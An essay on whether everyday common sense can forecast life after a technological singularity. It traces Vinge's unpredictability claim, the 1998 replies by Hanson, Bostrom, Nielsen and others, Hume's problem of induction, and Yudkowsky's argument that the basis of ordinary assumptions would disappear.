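# Can common sense be used to reason about life after a technological singularity?

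## The question and its terms

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more intelligent than humans begin to drive change. These minds are usually expected to be machines, but Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, also listed computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Some people who expect a singularity also say that nobody living before it can foresee the world after it. Anyone who describes life after a singularity relies on assumptions learned before it, and after so deep a change those assumptions might no longer hold. Whether ordinary reasoning is still useful depends a good deal on what the terms in the question mean, and people have used most of them in several ways.

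### Singularity and superintelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word its present use. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry comes from a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He compared the coming change to the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole because nobody could see into either. He was complaining partly as a novelist, and wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching singularity decades earlier, but he had in mind technological progress in general. Vinge specifically expected technology to produce something smarter than the people who made it.

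In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three senses of the word. In the loose sense, a singularity is any accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it is a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers prefers a moderate sense that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. In this sense, a machine that is better than humans at designing machines designs an even better one, and the process repeats until machines are far more intelligent than humans.

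Only the loose sense of "singularity" includes unpredictability, which is better left out of the definition. If the word means the point beyond which nobody can predict events, then nobody can predict what follows it by definition, and the open question is whether any such point lies ahead. Here the word means the point where the smarter minds begin to drive events. The unpredictability thesis, that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after that point, is a separate claim and needs its own argument.

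A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Chalmers suggests counting a system as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison assumes that one can measure intelligence across very different systems, which Chalmers grants is open to dispute. For his argument, he considers only what a system does, because machines with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

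### Four layers of common sense

Common sense here means the assumptions people reason from without arguing for them. It includes everyday facts, such as that a stone falls when let go. It includes social regularities, as when a man believes that his friend is in France because the friend wrote to him from there or had promised to go. It also includes means-end reasoning, as when a child who has burnt a hand on a candle keeps away from candles to avoid another burn. Its most basic parts are logic and arithmetic, such as the fact that three times five is half of thirty. All four examples come from *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), where the Scottish philosopher David Hume used them for a different purpose.

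### The argument

With these terms the argument against forecasting is short.

1. Ordinary assumptions owe their justification to regularities that people have observed.
2. A singularity would change those regularities.
3. So ordinary assumptions give no justified forecast of the world after a singularity.

Premise 1 is plausible for stones and friends but much less so for arithmetic. Hume held that Euclid's truths would remain certain even if nature had never contained a circle or a triangle, and on that view the argument does not apply to logic or arithmetic. But someone who knew only that three times five is half of thirty could not forecast anything. As Hume also pointed out, geometry helps people apply a law of motion, but only experience supplies the law. In means-end reasoning, the principle that a person who wants something has reason to do what brings it about may not rest on observation,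 but the knowledge of what brings it about certainly does.

Premise 2 is ambiguous, since "those regularities" could mean all of them or only some. If a singularity would change only some, then only the forecasts that rest on those lose their support. This reading is close to trivial, because the printing press changed some regularities too. The claim that a singularity would change all of them needs a defence. Yudkowsky (1998) attempted one in *Singularity Analysis*, using the term "foundation loss" for the disappearance of the causes that made our ordinary assumptions true.

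"Change" is ambiguous as well. It can mean a structural break, after which relations observed in earlier data no longer hold. The rule that computing speed doubles every two years could fail in this way. Chalmers quotes a calculation that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996 and later disowned. Suppose that each doubling takes two years of the designers' work, whoever the designers are. Once machines of human ability do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so within four years the old rule has failed completely, and only physical limits can stop the process. A forecaster who had extended the old curve would be wrong, but "speed" would still have the same meaning, so one could measure the forecast's error.

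Conceptual change is worse than a structural break because the terms of a forecast no longer apply after it, so the forecast is neither right nor wrong as stated. *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from cosmology. Physicists date events by the time since the Big Bang, so it is natural to ask what happened at time zero, but in the standard theory no event has that date. If physicists had used the logarithm of cosmic time instead, the supposed first moment would be at minus infinity and nobody would be tempted to ask about it. This example involves no change over time, but it shows how a familiar term can fail to apply. Similarly, a forecast of the world's population in 2200 could be neither right nor wrong if minds had by then learned to split and merge, and there was no longer a fact about how many of them there were. A careful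 forecaster can at least allow for a structural break by widening the margin of error, but a wider margin does not help when the quantity being forecast no longer exists.

### How much the conclusion rules out

Some versions of the conclusion are much stronger than others. The strongest is that nothing can be known. Yudkowsky (2007) describes this as the strong claim of an "event horizon" school, which argues that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level, so the future after smarter-than-human minds is "absolutely unpredictable". He attributes the school to Vinge and does not count himself a member. Another school, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, also uses the word "singularity" but contradicts this claim by extending smooth curves to predict, with fair precision, when future technologies will arrive.

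A more moderate conclusion is that we can know only the outlines of life after a singularity. The argument from superior intelligence, as summarized on LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, is that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be one yourself. This rules out only perfect prediction. Somebody who knew a superintelligence's goals could still expect it to reach them, without knowing how. Present-day physics also supplies some outlines of what could follow a singularity. Chalmers notes that the speed explosion cannot continue to infinity if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, or even if energy is merely finite.

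The weakest conclusion is that we can know less than usual. Vinge (2005) wrote in slides for a talk that what lies beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", a much milder claim than his 1993 statement that "our models must be discarded". The milder claim needs only the narrow reading of premise 2 and some reason to think the damage would be unusually large. The strongest claim requires that every regularity that could support a forecast stop holding.

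### Hume's problem is a different one

This may look like the problem of induction, which Hume raised in the same essay. He asked what justifies expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. Henderson reconstructs his argument in *The Problem of Induction*. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. Pure reasoning cannot establish this principle, because we can imagine without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already relies on it. So no argument supports the principle and, on a common reading of Hume, we have no justification for expecting the bread to nourish us.

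Hume's doubt about induction applies equally to every prediction, whether about tomorrow or the year after a singularity. Hume said he was quite satisfied on the point as an agent, but wanted an answer as a philosopher. By contrast, a forecaster who worries about a singularity can name a cause and has particular grounds for thinking it would upset particular regularities. For example, a commuter who has caught the 8.10 train every weekday for ten years has no reason to change her plans because of Hume's doubt, but she does if she sees a notice that the line closes on Monday. She uses induction to take the notice seriously, since such notices have usually been true.

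Hume came close to separating the problem of induction from the narrower claim that an argument about a singularity needs. He wrote that the hidden nature of some objects sometimes changes, and asked why this could not happen always and to all objects. The problem of induction comes from the step to "always" and "all", which an argument about a singularity can do without.

The difference affects what would count as an answer. Norton (2020), in the draft chapter *The Problem of Induction*, denies that any universal rule licenses induction and argues that particular facts about a subject license particular inferences within it. If so, a reason to doubt one of those facts undermines only the inferences that rest on it. On this view, a general defence of induction would not help the forecaster, who would still have to find out which facts a singularity would change. Norton's theory has its critics,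 but the commuter's case does not depend on it, because she can believe firmly in induction and still miss her train.

### Can common sense predict its own failure?

An objection from the opposite direction is that premise 2 is itself a forecast that people reach by common sense. They have watched computers improve, believe that better designers make better designs, and assume that rivals will not hold back for long. If we accept the conclusion and reject common sense, we seem to lose the grounds for premise 2 as well.

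For the most part it does not, because the grounds concern the approach to a singularity and the conclusion concerns what comes after. It is coherent to trust a way of reasoning up to that point and not beyond it. Vinge did this in 1993, when he used the steady improvement of computer hardware to put the event between 2005 and 2030. Similarly, the doubling calculation assumes that each doubling keeps taking two years of work, and derives from this that doublings will stop taking two calendar years. Norton makes the general point that circularity is not harmful by default, and that a critic has to show that it produces a contradiction or leaves something undetermined.

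The claim that nothing at all can be known about life after a singularity risks contradicting itself. Anyone who holds that a singularity would change the regularities, or that minds smarter than ours would drive events after it, already claims to know something about that world. To deny all knowledge of it, they would have to give up the premise that led to the denial. Defenders can say instead that nobody can know anything *useful*, which is how the unpredictability thesis is worded, but then they must explain why it would be useless to know that very capable minds were pursuing goals.

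### The comparison with general relativity

Vinge took the word "singularity" from physics and mathematics. Physics offers a case in which people have derived the limits of a theory from the theory itself. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function loses some regular property. The curve 1/x goes to infinity at x = 0. The curve |x|, the size of x without its sign, stays finite but has a corner at zero, where it has no single slope. Both curves are regular everywhere else. Vinge's use of the word requires only the loss of some regularity, as at the corner, and nothing has to become infinite.

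General relativity is Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity. In the 1960s Roger Penrose, Stephen Hawking and Robert Geroch proved that, under physically reasonable conditions such as energy never being negative, the theory makes singularities unavoidable in certain circumstances, including the collapse of matter into a black hole. On the usual criterion, a spacetime is singular if some path through it ends after a finite length, so that a particle following the path could go no further. Many physicists say that general relativity is "predicting its own demise" here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, because elsewhere in physics a singular result usually means that somebody has applied the equations outside their range. Others accept the singularities as surprising but consistent features of the universe. In *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities*, Crowther and De Haro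 (2021) find that two of their four attitudes call for removing the singularities, and that only one suggests the need for a quantum theory of gravity. The proofs establish that the singularities follow from the theory, but the claim that the theory fails there is an interpretation, though a popular one.

Physicists on both sides still use general relativity. *The effective field theory treatment of quantum gravity* (2012) reports that gravity and quantum mechanics work well together at ordinary scales, and that their combined treatment reaches its limit at the Planck energy, roughly ten billion billion times the energy in a proton's mass. *Quantum Gravity and Precision Tests* explains why not knowing the physics at such extremes doesn't prevent accurate calculations elsewhere. The unknown physics enters the equations as a large number of unknown constants, but only a few matter at low energies,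 so a finite number is enough for any chosen accuracy. Burgess (2003), in *Quantum Gravity in Everyday Life*, treats this method as the foundation for the precise predictions physicists now make with general relativity.

Common sense could likewise be reliable before a technological singularity and remain reliable afterwards about whatever the new minds leave alone or cannot alter. But the black hole comparison covers two kinds of ignorance, which writers on the singularity tend to confuse. No light escapes from inside a black hole's event horizon, so people outside never see an astronaut cross it. She notices nothing unusual as she crosses, and general relativity still describes her fall. The theory breaks down further in, at the black hole's own singularity. Foundation loss is comparable to that breakdown. Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example is comparable to the horizon, because the rules of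 chess still hold but the onlooker cannot tell which move is coming.

The comparison with physics fails where it would help a forecaster most. A physicist can calculate how far an experiment is from the Planck energy, and so how far to trust the equations there. Nobody has a similar scale for common sense. On such a scale, our expectations about a falling stone might be safe by many orders of magnitude, and those about a friend's promise by hardly any. The nearest substitute is the record of people who tried to forecast a change that would alter the ideas they were using to forecast it.

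## Vinge's claim that the future becomes unknowable, and the replies of 1998

Vinge was selling science fiction before he had a theory about the future. The first story he sold was about intelligence amplification, which means using computers to extend a person's own mind, and his "Bookworm, Run!" came out in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966. He proposed a sequel about a human with superhuman intelligence, but the editor, John W. Campbell Jr., turned it down, saying that nobody could write such a story.

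Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) repeats the anecdote from an overview by the writer Ted Chiang and calls Campbell's reason silly, since Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA and about atomic bombs before 1945. The comparison is poor because a novelist can describe a rocket without knowing how to build it, but a novelist whose superintelligent hero solves a hard problem has to either print the solution or leave it out. Leaving it out still gives the novelist plenty to write about, such as what the hero wanted, whether she got it and what the neighbours thought. So Campbell had a point about scenes that show the solution, and Vinge later made a similar point about history.

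In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he traced his use of the word "singularity" to a 1982 panel at an artificial intelligence conference, where he had said that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He liked to explain this by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, somebody could explain the place to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that people could understand the changes earlier inventions brought, as Twain could, but would not be able to understand those brought by superhuman minds.

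### The reasons in the 1993 essay

Vinge began his essay with the speed at which problems are solved. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tries out solutions in the world itself. People can ask "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge concluded that because machines would run such simulations much faster still, the new era would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

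Speed alone doesn't support the conclusion that the future becomes unknowable. It leaves a forecaster less time but doesn't change what happens. Vinge recognized this and distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock, from "strong superhumanity", which would be something more. He asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. If a similar gap separates us from some higher intelligence, no amount of extra thinking time would let us cross it. The essay offers the comparison with animals as a reason to expect such a gap but does little to establish that there is one. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event.

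His other reason is that the nature of the self would change. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem it was working on. He thought the ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds with thin connections between them, and so would not fit such a world. This argument is about conceptual change, and it doesn't depend on these minds being too clever for us to follow.

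The essay also describes life after the singularity. It says flatly that the new world "will involve extremely high-bandwidth networking", and expects it to have niches for machines of roughly human ability, which suggests that Vinge did not think the future wholly unknowable. The essay's best-known image, "an opaque wall across the future", describes what science fiction writers felt when they tried to extrapolate. Vinge's wording also varied. In the original, the change throws away "all the previous rules". The slightly altered magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), has "all the human rules", which would leave the laws of physics intact, though this may just be editing. Elsewhere he went further and said that things beyond the singularity were "completely unknowable", the phrase his critics attacked.

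### Three claims under one name

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and in September 1998 the discussion moved to the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, for two weeks of open argument. Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever match human minds, and in his replies he noted with interest that this group mostly objected to his claim that the future becomes unknowable.

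In his comment, *Singularity and Predictability*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three things people meant by "the singularity": extremely fast technological development (Verticality), the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence (Superintelligence), and a point after which nobody can foresee anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics (Unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but the first two could be true even if the third was false. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition, because it tended to create "a mental block".

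Bostrom pointed out that the third claim is a strong one, since it means that nobody could have knowledge of the world after the singularity, not just that nobody has much yet. If that were so, he argued, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because we could not anticipate how anything we do now would affect the world after it.

This makes it hard to find anyone who both believes the claim and acts on it, though the claim could still be true, because some outcomes may really be beyond anyone's influence. Vinge himself was not such a person. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions and could make things happen in less hostile ways, though it may not be clear "what the right guiding nudge really is". In 1998 he added that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

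Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. (Hanson later wrote a book on a related assumption, applying economics to a world of machine minds.) Bostrom suspected there might be no such competition, and in that case he proposed predicting the future from the superintelligence's values. People would build or become the first superintelligence, so they could influence its values, and its technology would let it reshape the world to fit those values. He suggested listing the values that influential people would plausibly hold at the time. Each value would be maximised by some state of the world, and the future should settle into one of these states. He called this the track hypothesis.

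The two methods cover a good deal between them, since one fits a world with many powers and the other a world with a single power, but each has a weak point. The forecast from values assumes that the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intended. Bostrom allowed that they might fail, and said that a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches was implausible only because nobody would choose to build one. But a builder could make one by mistake, and then we couldn't predict what it would do from the builders' values.

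Even a correct guess about the values might not yield much detail. Bostrom thought it might be hard to compute what the universe would look like if it contained the most pleasure possible, and that we might be unable to imagine how life in it would feel. He granted that posthumans could in that sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but denied that this would stop us from usefully predicting many aspects of what they did. Campbell's objection to Vinge's story also mixes up understanding a mind with predicting what it does, since an author who can't write the hero's thoughts may still know how the plot ends.

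### Why goldfish do not understand people

Hanson's own comment, *Some Skepticism*, challenged the goldfish comparison, which assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that none can understand another much higher up. Hanson replied that one mind's ability to understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all, and on how much it knows about minds. The best theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand us because they are restricted systems. People are general systems, and so, he thought, were some "really stupid" computer programs, which could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail. Understanding the new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet developed,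 but Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us.

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, made a similar argument from computing. He thought human and superhuman minds might differ only as an old computer with little memory differs from a new one with a lot, since both machines are computers. A computer differs in kind from a wristwatch, but Sullivan thought only faith supported the idea of another such gap between us and a superhuman mind. He believed a broad-minded person could understand anything a superintelligence did, "given time and data".

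Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computers, had already raised a difficulty with those last words on the list in July, in *Re: The Singularity* (1998). A quantum computer running Peter Shor's factoring algorithm should be able to factor numbers that an ordinary computer as big as the observed universe could not factor with the methods then known. Physicists believe that ordinary computers, including human brains, cannot efficiently follow the quantum computer's steps. So there may be thought processes that we could not follow in detail even in principle, because the universe doesn't hold enough time and memory.

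Yet the same example also supports Hanson's position, because a human invented the algorithm and proved that it works. Nielsen compared this to thermodynamics, which lets physicists state general laws about a complicated system without tracking its detailed mechanics. He thought an equally abstract framework could support broad statements about a superintelligence. He wanted such a framework but did not have one to offer.

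Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed" picture increasingly plausible. In this picture, the conscious part of a superhuman might not be much deeper than a human's. It would make decisions based on an enormous amount of unconscious work and seem to us like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

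Hanson is probably right that we are not like Vinge's goldfish, but his argument shows only that people could follow an explanation of life after the singularity, and nobody can give one beforehand. Mark Twain could have grasped the twenty-first century in a couple of days with a guide, but he could not have described it from his desk in 1890. Even if we are like Twain, we have to forecast without a guide, so Vinge's comparison of Twain and the goldfish as visitors tests the wrong ability.

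Hanson also saw no sharp horizon in the future, and thought that our view "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He based this partly on Vinge's own work, which had used present-day ideas about minds to work out how strange future minds could be. Hanson asked Vinge to disavow the "opaque wall", and quoted a complaint by Anders Sandberg, another commentator, that the word "unknowable" ended inquiry much as "It is the Will of God" does among believers.

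Hanson granted that we might find it very difficult to envision what our descendants and their machines would become over a billion years, but he objected that Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. If Vinge was right about the pace, prediction would become very difficult almost at once, and it would make little difference to a forecaster whether the future was a fog or a wall. Hanson therefore came to regard timing as the central issue, and he found Vinge's case for a fast change thin.

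### Limits that would bind any mind

In his comment for the exchange, Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". Predictions need not be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. The future would be wholly unpredictable only if we had no grounds for thinking any outcome more likely than another. In that case, the best forecast in the discussion might be that of Mitchell Porter, who said he had listed the possibilities and flipped a coin.

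Nielsen thought we could do better by finding out what no mind can do. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Physicists have good reason to think this is impossible, and the same limit would apply to a superintelligence. In 1982 two groups showed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. They used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits on future machines without new physics. Computer scientists have also proved that no ordinary computer, however clever its designer, can efficiently solve Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a vast logic circuit from a compressed description of it.

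Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal that humans could state, and whose success they could measure objectively, would be attainable. He now agreed that Nielsen had good examples of such goals that would not be attainable.

The concession did little to weaken his position, because Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability already makes an exception for what we can deduce from physics, such as the light barrier. Knowing about the light barrier also doesn't help us predict whether there will still be wages or marriages. Nielsen conceded that his constraints were "arguably not so interesting". He wasn't sure that people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which forecasters predict badly even in ordinary times.

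He also made a suggestion that bears more directly on everyday life. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they dominate different things. A superintelligence might likewise care about something people have never competed for, and human affairs outside its interests would stay "as predictable -- or as mercurial -- as before". Vinge liked this idea and wondered whether the new minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He added that some "second and third rate superhumans" might unfortunately be stuck in our neighbourhood.

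Max More, a writer on the future of technology, gave a different reason to expect continuity. A superintelligence would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations to change the world. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His argument assumes that a superintelligence would still depend on the human economy, which may be true in the first years. When the novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point, Vinge answered that superhumans would probably soon have an infrastructure of their own.

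### What insects know about people

The programmer Hal Finney, whom Hanson had invited but who was not among the thirteen, posted his argument to the email list. Finney (1998) objected to the common argument that we can know nothing about posthumans because they would be to us as we are to insects. He thought this underestimated insects. They may not understand anything in our sense, but their instincts contain a model of the world that includes flowers, predators and hunger. He asked whether that model predicts humans about as well as it predicts everything else the insect deals with.

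He thought that, on the whole, it does. A butterfly keeps away from large animals, and this rule serves it well because some people who come near butterflies want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people for a very long time without any idea of what a city is. Humans might similarly draw some simple, correct conclusions about minds they could never fully appreciate.

The argument works well against the claim that a large gap in intelligence rules out all useful prediction, but it is less encouraging about our own chances. Natural selection fitted fleas to living with people over many generations, without fleas working out how in advance, and we see the kinds that succeeded. Nobody before a singularity has dealt with a superintelligence, and there may not be time for many failures. A butterfly's model also covers only what butterflies have regularly met. It handles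 a child with a net, but it contains nothing about a farmer who plans to plough up the meadow next week, which may matter more to the butterfly.

### "Qualitatively less understandable"

On 16 September Vinge restated his position. He wrote that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that this left the form of the posthuman world entirely open, and that he enjoyed speculating about it, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so.

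Hanson forwarded the message to the list and replied about half an hour later, beginning "O.K. Uncle". He had built the discussion around Vinge because he thought Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to go with it. Now, Hanson wrote, Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Earlier that month Hanson had been friendlier to the same claim. He had said it was hard to object to, and added that Vinge for some reason still liked the word "unknowable".

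His irritation is understandable, but the formula does have some content. It means that the coming change differs in kind from earlier ones, so our long record of getting used to new inventions is a poor guide to it. That could be false, and probably is if Hanson is right about the goldfish. Vinge never quite settled on it. In his replies he called the mild form of the claim "still very credible" and said that intuition made him support the strong form too. Years later, in the Lightspeed interview, he was still telling the goldfish story.

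Vinge accepted that his claim does not apply to everyone. A friend in robotics had told him that the future would not be unintelligible to somebody "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and that he intended to ride it. Vinge agreed that people who became more than human would see only a horizon that moved ahead of them. This exception does not help a forecaster who has to make predictions before any such increase in intelligence.

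The strong thesis did not hold up as a claim about what can be known in advance. Vinge had no argument for it, and he kept describing a world that, according to the thesis, nobody could describe. Even Hanson accepted the mild thesis. The critics' own examples support a position between the two. They could state physical limits, and they could say what would follow *if* the new minds had certain goals or competed with one another. Nobody offered a confident account of institutions or daily life, where people use most of their common sense. In the interview, Vinge himself did not go as far as saying that all common sense would fail. He said that if networks of embedded computers made the world "wake up", then "a lot of our common sense about the world" would no longer be valid.

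Vinge's point about the self held up better than his goldfish comparison, because the critics hardly addressed it. Bostrom's forecast from economic rationality depends on there being several independent agents. The short 1996 scenario that Vinge attached to his replies describes billions of linked minds whose boundaries keep shifting. The losers in a competition continue to take part, somewhat as they do among bacteria or merged companies. It is unclear how many agents that is, or whether they are independent.

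Sullivan observed on the list that firms in Silicon Valley already merge, split and recombine in this way, and that large organisations already make things, such as the Boeing 747, that are too complex for any one person to understand fully. He added that human beings could dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national output. If so, a forecast of output might come true even though average income per person could no longer be calculated, because there would be no people left to count.

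Each of the critics' forecasts depends on an assumption about physics, competition or the persistence of goals that must still hold after the singularity. Damien Broderick, a science fiction writer, had suggested that game theory and the laws of physics might be the only old lessons to remain useful. In one of the thirteen comments, Yudkowsky argued that the basis of ordinary assumptions would disappear, and he did not exempt even game theory or the laws of physics.

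## Yudkowsky's argument that the basis of ordinary assumptions would disappear

Yudkowsky expanded his comment in Hanson's discussion into the essay *Singularity Analysis* because contributors were limited to 1,500 words. He announced the essay, subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", on the Extropians list on 7 September 1998. Most of it concerns how quickly a machine could improve itself and what it would want. In the last part, he argues that people living before the singularity cannot understand it, for two reasons. The first is that some processes are too complex for a human brain, which he calls the complexity barrier. The second is foundation loss, which he also calls the simplicity barrier.

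Yudkowsky's argument excludes any people who are shielded from the change. Earlier in the essay, he lists sixteen ways in which something might shield human life, which he calls Zone Barriers after a device in one of Vinge's novels. In one that he rates as moderately probable, superintelligences find our universe inhospitable and easy to escape, so they leave, and humanity keeps an untouched world where common sense would still work. This is a large exception, because someone who wonders whether her grandchildren will quarrel over her estate is asking about life behind such a barrier, if one exists.

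### Simulating a mind and understanding it

The complexity barrier grew out of a dispute with Damien Sullivan that was already under way in December 1996, in an email thread called *Re: Singularity-worship*. Sullivan borrowed two toy programming languages from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. In BlooP, a programmer has to fix in advance how many times a loop can run, which makes some computations impossible. FlooP removes this restriction and can compute anything that any known computer can. A third, hypothetical language, GlooP, would compute still more, but it may be impossible. Sullivan suspected that human thought was like FlooP. If so, future minds would be vastly better than us at inventing things, but they would have no ideas we couldn't understand.

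Yudkowsky replied that minds also differ in what they can take in as a single unit. He imagined a mind that perceived all of human knowledge at once, as we see a picture. Our brains could only simulate its basic ideas "through billions of years of labor", so it was "practically irrelevant" that both minds could in theory run the same computations. Sullivan answered that this conceded his point, because a dog could think for a billion years without reaching human thought, while Yudkowsky accepted that a human could eventually work through the superior mind's thoughts. In July 1998 Sullivan wrote that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer", unless he ran out of memory. Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, was also sceptical, and wrote that if superintelligences were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, our sciences of mind must have failed badly.

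In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called Sullivan's claim "flat wrong", though he added that this was much better than "not even wrong". He argued that a person could simulate a process without being able to understand it. His example uses a Turing machine, a simplified computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine has a fixed number of states, and its current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it does next. Suppose that no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) states can produce a certain output. Such outputs must exist, because there are infinitely many possible outputs but only finitely many smaller machines. A person with unlimited paper and time could carry out every step. But the brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, so each would have to hold ten thousand states to represent the whole machine. The person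 could follow small pieces of the process but could never represent what the whole was doing, let alone notice anything interesting about it.

The mathematics is sound, but the example supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky wanted. A machine might need a quintillion states only because it prints an enormous list of random digits. A superior mind could remember the list, but it would understand no more about it than we do, because the only thing to understand is that the digits are random. Yudkowsky also thought it "questionable" that future minds would work with such quantities.

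Yudkowsky's better argument is that a mind has levels of organization that nobody sees by working through its steps. He wrote that if he simulated all your neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse your high-level thoughts. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, an essay on his website, a human called Carol carries out a superintelligence's operations on a tape. She is soon bored, because each step is much like the last and she cannot see the higher levels. Yudkowsky thought that even a short program could be beyond our understanding if too many of its properties interacted for a person to hold them in mind together. This is a good answer to Sullivan's slogan, but it doesn't rule out that somebody could explain the higher levels to Carol in terms she could follow.

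Whether people could understand the new world once it existed matters less to a forecaster than it did to Sullivan and Yudkowsky, because a forecaster has to invent that world. Sullivan admitted in 1996 that even if people could understand it, "that doesn't mean it's very inventable". Yudkowsky said he might even bet that the behaviour people could observe would follow a few simple rules.

Sullivan also gave an example of a change that anybody could understand but that would still end ordinary life, and was willing to call it a singularity. In the example, someone turns the Earth into microscopic machines, organizes them into a new brain for himself, and uses it to solve a difficult game of FreeCell, a computer card game.

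### Where ordinary assumptions come from

Yudkowsky wrote that when people picture an unfamiliar future, they take the world they know, change something in it and work out the consequences. He thought this was a mistake because it assumes that whoever made the new world would also start from the old one.

Yudkowsky's evidence came mainly from programming. Cooks and writers of constitutions have limited control over their material and mostly adapt what already exists, but programmers control nearly everything in a program and sometimes discard much of it. He had thrown away hundreds of kilobytes of his own code after a single good idea. Programmers seldom start again from nothing, which he attributed to a shortage of time, money and patience. He argued that a superintelligence would not have these limits, so it would rebuild the world and keep an old feature only if it would have invented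 that feature anyway.

Yudkowsky therefore proposed that anyone who makes an argument about life after the singularity must be able to explain it to a "blank-slate AI", a mind with no human assumptions. "Their computers will give off heat" probably passes this test, but "They will still enjoy chocolate" fails, because the AI has no sense of taste and has never needed sugar, and somebody would have to give it a reason to want either.

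Yudkowsky then asked where our assumptions come from. People take something for granted after seeing that it usually happens. It happens because of a long chain of causes, and he believed that all such chains lead back to evolution, the physics of everyday objects, or game theory, which studies how agents act when the result also depends on what others do. For example, most of us assume that people lock their doors at night. People sleep at night because they evolved to do so, a locked door keeps others out because solid objects do not pass through each other, and there are burglars because some people want what others have.

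He gave a reason why each of the three would go:

- **Evolution** sometimes produces better designs than human engineers do, but it could not compete with a superintelligent designer. A superintelligence might still breed programs by something like natural selection. It would choose them for how well they did a job, so they would lack the wasteful traits that living things have because they must survive and reproduce.
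- **Everyday physics** is "hideously wasteful". A basketball in flight contains septillions of particles that could serve as parts of a quantum computer, and all they do is trace one curve. A superintelligence could simulate the ball with a tiny fraction of them and use the rest for something else. The laws of physics would still apply, since the computer would run on them, but there would be no more basketballs.
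- **Game theory** accounts for most social emotions and so, Yudkowsky thought, for most of human society. Superintelligences might all want the same thing, have as much as they need, or not be separate agents. If they did compete, their methods would be either too simple to need conscious attention or too complex to look anything like human society.

"Once you zap the Big Three," Yudkowsky concluded, "you've pretty much zapped everything." In the locked-doors example, this would leave programs that never sleep, running on a computer made out of the house, with nothing worth stealing. There would be no doors to leave open, so the old assumption would be inapplicable rather than strictly false. Foundation loss is therefore mainly an argument for conceptual change. It is a better argument than Vinge's goldfish because it gives a mechanism whose steps a reader can check.

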